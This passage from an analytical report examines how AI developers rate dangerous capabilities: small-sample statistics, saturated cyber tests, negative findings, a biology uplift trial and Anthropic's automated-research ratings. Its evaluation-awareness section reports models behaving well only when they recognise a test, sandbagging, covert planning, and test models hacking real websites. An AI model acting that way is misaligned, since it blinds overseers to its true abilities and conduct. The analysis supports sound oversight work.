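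With only ten attempts per version, the apparent doubling of the success rate could be due to chance. The exact binomial method, which gives slightly wider intervals than the Wilson formula, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the first version and 26 to 88 per cent for the second. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

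Other evidence makes it more likely that the model really improved. The newer version completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never finished it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also describes the version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April as much stronger than an early one. Some benchmark results came from the early version, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, so people who said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 may have been right about the version they had in mind.

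How much the uncertainty matters depends on the threshold. If a developer's threshold is that a model can complete such an attack at all, both versions reach it, since one success is enough. If the threshold is success in at least half of attempts, neither result shows whether it has been met, because both intervals include 50 per cent.

The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network, so the results may overstate what it could do against a well-protected company. The limit of 100 million tokens may have lowered the score, because the first version was still making progress when it ran out.

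### Saturated tests

AISI also has a set of shorter cyber tasks, from which it estimates time horizons. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The results show that both models can handle tasks of about this length, but not how much longer a task they could handle.

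AISI deliberately keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The low limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the resulting scores understate what each model can do. A developer that cited such a score to support a rule-out would be arguing that the model is weak from a test that held its performance down.

A developer typically rules out a dangerous capability by showing that the model fails at something easier than the real task. If the model cannot break into a practice network, for example, it probably cannot break into a bank's network. Once the model passes every practice test, the developer can no longer make this argument, even though a real bank's defences might still stop the model.

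This can happen quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts. Harder tests restore the argument for a while. AISI is building simulations with active defences, but developers may have to issue risk ratings before such tests are ready.

In the meantime, developers rely on weaker evidence. METR found that when most of Anthropic's tests for automated research became saturated, the company based its February verdict mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident by August, partly because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in capability.

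### Evaluation awareness

Testers usually assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. This assumption fails if the model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

The problem is most serious for tests of conduct, such as whether a model will sabotage its developer's work. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass, and its good results are then weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed.

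A model might also recognise a test of dangerous skills and deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The low score would look the same as one caused by a real lack of ability, and a better harness or a larger budget might not raise it. Anthropic's February Risk Report discusses whether sandbagging could distort the company's assessment of what its models can do.

Testers have no reliable way to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Sometimes it mentions the test in its written reasoning, and they can count how often. Researchers at Anthropic found such signs in some simulated deployments, so they took their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned being tested. They warn that this is "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, also reports "concerning hints related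 to evaluation awareness".

A model can also mistake reality for a test. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar quotes the company's account of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but it "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". As with a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, its belief about being tested influenced what it did.

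In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its behavioral tests. thezvi thinks it could undermine them considerably, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned. This objection is strong because such a model would have the most to gain from behaving well under test, and is the kind that is most important to catch.

Anthropic also judged it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a plan without revealing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that this judgement could be wrong and that many of the report's other claims would then fail. As thezvi points out, much of the evidence comes from evaluations, so a model that could hide that it knows it is being tested might also make its covert capabilities look weak. He finds some of the other evidence reassuring.

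Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations caused the uncertainty behind the higher misalignment rating in August, according to a system card that Anthropic published in September. The company found these incidents by reviewing records of what its models had done, so a developer's search for such incidents can affect a rating as much as the test scores do.

### What a reader needs in order to discount a rating

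If a report only lists its settings, such as a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt, a reader can guess that the score is too low but not by how much. A second score, at a higher limit, would show how fast the score rises with the limit. In AISI's example, a reader who knew that each doubling added 5.4 points could estimate the score for an attacker with a larger budget, at least within the range that AISI tested.

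Developers can do the same for the other choices they can vary, by reporting scores with a basic harness and the best one available, with and without refusals, and under each rule for cheating. If the verdict stays the same throughout, readers need not worry much about those choices. If it changes, as it would for GPT-5.6 Sol with the imagined pass mark, readers should treat it as undecided.

The developer has to state other facts directly because there is no second score to report for them. Readers need to know the number of attempts, whether the developer has changed the model since the test, whether the testers gave it extra training, and how many of the tests were saturated. For tests of conduct, a developer can report how often the model mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did.

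A report can state the main conditions behind a result in one sentence. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's set.

But a developer can disclose only what it knows about its own tests. According to thezvi, models in some of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, after similar events at OpenAI. Until then, even a complete description of the intended set-up would have been wrong about how these tests actually ran.

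## Reporting that a dangerous capability was not found

A developer that tests for a dangerous capability and does not find it cannot prove that the model lacks it. An honest report therefore gives both the test result and the chance that the model has the capability anyway. That chance depends on how many attempts the model made and how likely the tests were to reveal the capability.

### What zero successes can rule out

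A model that fails all ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack could still have a true success rate well above zero. For example, a model that succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts will fail ten in a row about one time in nine.

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A model with a higher success rate would fail all n attempts less than 5% of the time. For about 30 or more attempts, 3 ÷ n is a close approximation to the bound.

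| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with this | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column matters when an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds on 2 per cent of tries, an attacker has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.98^100), yet a developer that ran 60 tests on the same model would have about a 30 per cent chance of seeing no successes. Extra tries help the attacker less if the model keeps making the same mistake.

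OpenAI's tests of o3 included a simulated attack on the network of a small online shop. OpenAI ran it 30 times without giving the model any help, and o3 never succeeded, so the upper bound on its success rate is 9.5 per cent per attempt. OpenAI's main measure was whether a model succeeds at least once in twelve attempts, and a model with a 9.5 per cent success rate would do so 70 per cent of the time. o3 also failed all 16 runs of an easier scenario, for which the bound is 17 per cent.

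Partial progress can show how close a model with no successes came to succeeding. In the shop network, OpenAI's models did not get very far without help, which suggests that their true success rate was well below the bound. In the easier scenario, o4-mini, a smaller model in the same report, reached every milestone and failed only at the final step. Both results count as zero successes, but the second is much less reassuring.

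OpenAI's usual method for calculating 95% intervals doesn't work when a model fails every attempt. The method repeatedly draws new samples from the attempts already made at each problem, so every sample consists of failures and the interval runs from zero to zero. OpenAI warns that the method can give intervals that are too narrow when the success rate is near 0 or 100 per cent and there are few attempts.

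### Why related tasks count for less

The formula treats each failure as independent evidence. If ten tasks all require the same trick, a model that cannot do the trick will fail all ten, and the developer learns little more than it would from one. Repeating a single task has the same drawback. Thirty failures on one simulated shop's network are good evidence about that network but weaker evidence about others.

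Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of tasks. If n tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 60 tasks in six groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 60 ÷ 5.5, or about 11, so the bound after 60 failures is roughly 24 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

### How a negative result changes the probability

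The bound describes how often a model succeeds in a test, but a trustee wants to know how likely the model is to have the dangerous capability. To work that out, the developer needs an estimate of that likelihood from before the test, along with the test's detection rate and false-alarm rate. The detection rate is how often the test is positive for a model that has the capability, and the false-alarm rate is how often it is positive for a model that lacks it.

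If 1,000 models each had a 20 per cent chance of having the capability, about 200 would have it and 800 would lack it. A test with a detection rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would miss 60 of the 200 and correctly clear 760 of the 800. Of the 820 models with a negative result, 60, or about 7 per cent, would have the capability.

| Detection rate | Capable models missed | Other models cleared | Chance of the capability after a negative result |
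|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 760 | 3% |
| 70% | 60 | 760 | 7% |
| 40% | 120 | 760 | 14% |
| 20% | 160 | 760 | 17% |

This calculation uses Bayes' rule. The probability after a negative result is q(1 − d) ÷ [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)], where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and q is the starting probability.

If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 5 per cent, a director should still add it after a negative result from the 70 per cent test. With these figures, only a test that detects the capability more than 80 per cent of the time would bring the probability below 5 per cent. The probability after a negative result also depends on the starting estimate. If that estimate is 50 per cent, a negative result on the 70 per cent test lowers it to about 24 per cent.

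Developers rarely publish a test's detection rate, but it can sometimes be roughly estimated from the pass mark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models find errors in laboratory procedures. Twelve scientists with doctorates also took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 per cent, as an indicative threshold. About four in five of these experts would therefore score below it. If a dangerous model is one with the skills of a randomly chosen expert, the test alone would detect it about 20 per cent of the time, and a negative result would hardly change the estimated probability that the model is dangerous. OpenAI combines the test with several others, which together should detect more.

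Weak elicitation also lowers the detection rate. OpenAI avoids one source of missed capabilities by counting refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer 30 per cent of the time.

A second negative result lowers the probability that the model has the capability only if the second test can detect what the first one missed. If that probability starts at 20 per cent, negative results from two independent tests, each with a 70 per cent detection rate, lower it to about 2 per cent. If both tests would miss the capability for the same reason, such as a poor harness, the second result barely lowers it.

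### The novice biology trial

A test of the model alone cannot show how much it helps people, so researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with people who do not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report what they describe as the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory.

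The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Those in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

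The five tasks resembled steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each participant was in. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

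| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | About 0.97 to 1.60 |
| All three core tasks, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 86 per cent probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

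Other results also favoured the AI group. Its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit, so quoting only half of their conclusion could support either side of the debate.

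The trial may understate what AI could do for a determined novice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But they also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and separate tasks, which left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

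The result also does not apply to work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The odds of a correct answer rose about fourfold, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 6.9. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well. A developer that cited only the laboratory trial would leave out the stage of the work where AI seems to help most.

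### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as strong. If a result is not significant, either there is no effect or the study was too small to show it. The interval for the biology trial's main outcome includes both possibilities. The Internet group's completion rate was 6.6 per cent, and the interval is compatible with AI cutting that rate to under 2 per cent or raising it to about 17 per cent.

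The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance of finding, usually 80 or 90 per cent. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the observed completion rate of 6.6 per cent, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a near doubling to 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 17 per cent.

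Researchers can support a claim of "no meaningful uplift" with equivalence testing. They decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within it. For a dangerous capability, only the upper end of the interval needs to be below the margin. The biology trial's interval stops at 2.62, so the trial would pass if the margin were a threefold increase but fail if it were a 50% increase.

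A trial would need about 1,070 people per group, roughly fourteen times as many as this one had, to rule out a relative increase of 50 per cent in the main outcome. This assumes that AI has no effect and that the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of ruling out such an increase. For an outcome as common as success in growing cells, about 60 people per group would be enough. A developer can therefore learn more from a trial of a given size by measuring intermediate steps, but success in one step is weaker evidence about the whole route to a weapon.

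Medical researchers learned about this problem from their own negative trials. In 1995 the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned in the *British Medical Journal* that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. One of their examples was clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack. Most individual trials had found no significant benefit, but together they showed that the treatment cut deaths by about a fifth. Under the CONSORT guidelines for reporting medical trials, researchers should now give the size of an effect and an interval around it. Hong and colleagues followed these guidelines, so readers can see how little the main result excludes.

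### Four ways to word a negative finding

Developers and their outside testers use several phrases for a capability or a danger that they did not find:

| Wording | What it claims | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Does not reach" the threshold | The developer judges that the model lacks the capability | How close the model came, and how sure the developer is |
| "No evidence of" the capability | Nobody has shown that the model has it | Whether anyone ran a test that could have shown it |
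| "Unlikely to" have it | The probability is below one half | Whether it is 40 per cent or 0.1 |
| "Cannot rule out" the capability | The probability is too high to dismiss | Whether it is 2 per cent or 90 |

After the negative result in the worked example, there was a 7 per cent chance that the model had the capability. A developer could truthfully describe this in any of the four wordings, but the wordings would leave readers with very different impressions.

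A finding that a model "does not reach" a risk threshold is useful for deciding whether to trigger safeguards, but it can mislead as a summary of the evidence. In the o3 report, OpenAI states that the model was not High in any area. It says later in the report that several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a warning that someone who read only the verdict would miss.

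"No evidence of" is the weakest of the four phrases, since it is also true of a model that nobody has tested. A developer could say "cannot rule out" of almost any model, however thoroughly tested, because no finite number of failures brings the upper bound on the model's success rate to zero. "Unlikely to" at least indicates that the developer considers the probability low, and a developer that can make that judgment can usually add a rough figure.

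### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, a developer may make a precautionary designation and apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for non-novel weapons, a forerunner of CB-1, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models.

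By February 2026, Anthropic's summary of its risks no longer made clear whether Anthropic had found the capability for non-novel weapons or was still acting as a precaution. The summary gave a verdict on capability for novel weapons but not for non-novel ones.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave the agent fifteen virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, and the agent failed them too. But it correctly answered four of ten very difficult questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.

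Seven outside experts thought the agent would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set back even partly experienced users by months. OpenAI based its decision on small improvements that had accumulated in models already close to the threshold. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Boaz Barak said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although the company could not be sure that it was dangerous.

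In cybersecurity, OpenAI reached this point with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It had described two earlier coding models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable but not High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which cover hacking challenges, real software flaws and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because none of the tests includes a well-defended target.

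The difference between the two most recent models may have been small. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High. On the test OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent. Each model made three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the gap is about three successful attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. The models may have differed more clearly on the simulated networks.

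Suppose every model with High capability passes all three tests, but so do half of the models without it. A model that fails any test therefore does not have High capability. If a model had a 20 per cent chance of having High capability before testing, passing all three raises that chance to 33 per cent. The model probably still lacks High capability, but a safeguard that is worth adding whenever the chance exceeds 5 per cent is well worth adding here.

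### What precaution gains and hides

The main benefit of precautionary designation is that developers add safeguards without waiting for proof that might come only from an attack. It also gives them less reason to argue that the evidence is inconclusive, since inconclusive evidence is enough to trigger safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for this approach. NTI's *Risky Business* lists OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent among practices that other developers could adopt.

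The drawback is that readers may mistake a precaution for a finding. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). In its report, OpenAI said only that it was treating the model as High and could not be certain that the model had the capability. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) said in the text that ChatGPT agent "might" raise the risk, but the headline omitted that uncertainty.

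The loss grows as more models are rated this way. OpenAI used almost identical wording for GPT-5's main reasoning model, and by February 2026 it was treating other models in the GPT-5 series as High in biology too. If ten models each have a 30 per cent chance of having a capability, about three of them probably have it, but a reader who sees ten High ratings may think all ten do. The rating would also stay the same if the chance for the newest model rose from 30 per cent to 95, although officials preparing for an attack would want to know about the increase.

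A developer may also have less reason to keep testing once the safeguards are in place, because a clearer answer would change nothing until the model approached the next level. Printing a probability beside the label would at least show readers how much uncertainty remains.

### A model sentence for a negative finding

Developers already have a standard for much of what a negative report should contain, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under it, developers are expected to state which results would rule a capability in or out, how many times they ran the test, how uncertain the scores are and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. They are also expected to state whether they registered those conditions in advance, which makes it harder to move the pass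 mark after seeing the score.

The checklist has no item for the detection rate or for the probability that remains after the test. Both involve judgement, and a developer may prefer to give ranges. But without them, a reader cannot tell a thorough search from a superficial one. With the figures used above, and assuming 60 unrelated tasks, a developer could write:

"The model failed all 60 tasks with its refusals removed and access to our best tools, so its true success rate on such tasks is probably below 5 per cent. We estimate that these tests would detect the dangerous capability 70 per cent of the time if the model had it. We therefore put the chance that the model has it at about 7 per cent, down from 20 per cent before testing."

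## One rating traced back to its evidence: Anthropic on automated research, 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research and development (R&D) "Very low", without giving a probability. The concern is that AI models might learn to do research with little human help and so speed up progress in whole technical fields. Anthropic thinks this could bring enormous benefits, but it also describes two dangers. The acceleration could upset the balance of power within and between countries if people controlled the models, and models with dangerous goals of their own could cause catastrophic harm. The company is most interested in AI research, because rapid progress there could create many other risks.

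METR reviewed this part of the report and saw the questions in the staff survey behind it, which Anthropic had not published. Readers can use METR's findings to compare the rating with the staff's answers.

### From sixteen answers to "very low"

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, focuses on the survey question of whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

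Eleven people chose that answer and five gave others. Anthropic contacted the five again and reported in the system card for Opus 4.6 that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no.

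The finding became firmer as it moved from the survey to the front of the report:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 people put the chance under 50%; 5 gave other answers |
| After the follow-up | 15 put it under 50%; 1 never directly answered |
| Body of the Risk Report | "None of the participants believed" that the model met the threshold. It was not at "(or very close to)" the point of fully automating R&D |
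| Summary table | The model was "far from" being able to do so |
| Rating | "Very low" |

A model can be "not very close to" a threshold without being far from it. The rating also changed, from "low for the time being" in the body of the report to "Very low" in the summary table. METR also noticed that the report had dropped the word "modest" from its account of the question. Staff had doubted that modest improvements would enable the model to replace a researcher, but the report made it seem that they doubted improvements of any size would.

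### What "none of the participants believed" could mean

In everyday speech, someone who gives an event a 45 per cent chance does not believe it will happen, and in that sense Anthropic's sentence was true of the fifteen people who answered. But a risk rating depends on how likely the event is, and the survey answers could not show whether people put the chance at 45 per cent or close to zero.

All 16 people would have ticked the same box if each had put the chance at 1 per cent, or if each had put it at 45 per cent. They would also have done so if twelve had put it at 5 per cent and four at 45, an average of 15 per cent. A trustee whose break-even probability is 5 per cent should do nothing in the first case and add a safeguard in the other two. Even an average above one half is compatible with the final count, because fifteen people just under 50 per cent and one at 100 would average about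 53. Such extreme views are very unlikely, but the survey does not show that.

The sentence also covered only 16 people, not Anthropic's staff in general. Even if the fifteen had been a random sample, the lack of any "50 per cent or more" answers would be compatible with up to 18 per cent of staff holding that view. METR considered the small sample a minor weakness. It advised Anthropic to survey more people next time and to describe what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

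Other features of the survey may have led staff to give lower answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level of protection it might have had to apply, and told staff at the start that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it plausible that this wording made staff somewhat more likely to understate the model's capabilities. It saw nothing improper in telling staff the survey's purpose, and it rated the framing, too, as a minor issue.

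The follow-up could lower the count even if nobody felt pressured, because Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied a higher risk. Suppose that 4 of the 16 really thought the model would reach the threshold, and that a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and gave the opposite answer. Six people would then give the higher answer, but only three would mean it. Questioning only those six would correct the three mistaken answers and leave a count of three instead of four, because Anthropic would not question the person who had chosen the lowest answer by mistake. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

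Staff may also be poor judges of this. METR's doubts come partly from its 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when the tools had slowed them by 19 per cent. Those programmers overrated AI, so the trial is a reason to distrust such answers in general, but it does not suggest that Anthropic's staff underrated the model. METR especially doubted that people could judge the limits of a model they had not used for long.

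Anthropic could have avoided most of this with little effort. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage. Anthropic could then have published the spread of the 16 numbers in one line.

### Why a correct verdict can still lack support

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed if that had been its only evidence.

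Most of the evidence that persuaded METR was not in the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated much of a dangerous field of science. This absence of reports is stronger evidence than most findings of "no evidence" because many people had both the model and a reason to try, although secret work could have gone unreported. Anthropic also sent METR an analysis of how staff used the model, benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this material meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough without the evidence from outside Anthropic. Someone who read the report in February had neither the private material nor the evidence from months of public use.

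Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. METR agreed with both claims, but for two reasons it was uncertain whether the first followed from the second.

The first is that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the overall direction, progress might still become fast enough to cause the harms Anthropic describes. Staff who doubted that a model could replace a colleague may still have thought it could do most of that colleague's work.

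METR's other reason was that it wanted an explicit argument that models would automate AI research before other fields, such as weapons research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for R&D in general, on the grounds that it understands that field best. METR thought the proxy was probably a good one, but did not investigate this deeply because it lacks expertise in the other fields.

The risk of a catastrophe is the chance that the model has the capability multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if it does. The survey put the first number somewhere below 50 per cent and did not limit the second. If "very low" meant less than 1 per cent, the survey could support that rating only if the second number were below about 2 per cent. Anthropic based its argument on capability and did not give the second number.

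This verdict, if correct, is enough for a reader who needs no other, but it is no reason to trust the same method for the next model. A company that repeated the survey would get the same reassuring result even if its staff put the new model at 45 per cent. Good evidence also lets readers work out what would overturn a verdict. Here, the saturated tests could not have overturned it, and the survey result would have changed only once someone's estimate reached 50 per cent.

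The label showed none of this. Of the four ratings in Anthropic's summary table, "Very low" for automated R&D was the only one without a qualifier. A trustee who relied on the table could reasonably have concluded that automated R&D was the most secure of the four.

The two-word rating also did not show which models it covered. Anthropic's claim applied to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Neither the rating nor METR's review covered the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners had been using since April.

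### The August rating

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated R&D as low, with less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

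Whether the rating rose between February and August depends on which part of the February report is used for comparison. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes the rating as staying at "low" but "with noticeably less conviction". That is correct if August's rating is compared with the body of the February report. A reader who compared it with the "Very low" in February's summary table would conclude that the risk had risen by one level.

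The threshold had also changed since February, when staff judged whether a model could stand in for a junior researcher. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic now draws the line where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems that develop their own successors.) This threshold is closer to the danger METR had described in May, because research can double in speed while people are still in charge of it. It also makes the verdict depend on a number that outsiders can in principle check.

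thezvi finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule, but he complains that developers change their rules too readily, especially in response to a pending event. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, a developer would rewrite the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event, and he wants companies to honour their thresholds even then. If he is right about this, a threshold verdict loses much of its value as a trigger, which is the job that labels do best.

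Anthropic published some figures relevant to its rating. On a test of how well models can substitute for its own researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2, a stronger model used only inside the company, scored 62.8 per cent. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 per cent, more than its successor, Mythos 5, so either the test is noisy or it measures something other than general ability. On Anthropic's broader index of capabilities (AECI), which combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. thezvi equates that lead with about a month of progress, but suspects that this is an underestimate because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work rather than general skill.

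Neither measure shows whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. A reader would need to know what score on the substitution test corresponds to research at double speed. A model that can do 62.8 per cent of a set of research tasks might double a laboratory's pace, or it might not speed up the slowest part of the work.

### METR's review in November

Anthropic invited METR to check the claim that its models had not reached the line. METR spent 11 weeks on the review and published it on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

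This time METR had much more evidence than a survey. Drawing on METR's account, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists evidence including scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In May, METR had recommended using algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs as measures because they could show acceleration earlier than a staff survey.

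Using Anthropic's own index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, it judged that the rate of improvement had doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

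A threshold at 2 falls inside that interval. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. The verdict also depends on which acceleration counts. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If only that part counts, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.7, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. "Crossed" and "not crossed" are both defensible, and a yes-or-no verdict would not show how close the case is.

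These figures describe the year to October, while the August rating was about July. An earlier estimate that lacked the newest internal models was about 1.7, according to thezvi, which suggests that the case that the threshold had been crossed was weaker in the summer. Ajeya Cotra of METR said in November that the threshold appears to have been crossed already, based on her reading of her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy. Her view does not contradict METR's more cautious finding, which was about the July models. "Plausible" is still vague, and could mean a probability of 20 per cent or 60 per cent.

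The new evidence again included staff opinion. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had claimed half that. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real, because faster workers cannot speed up many parts of research, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish. But anyone relying on the poll alone would have badly misjudged the pace of progress, and METR considers such self-reports hard to interpret.

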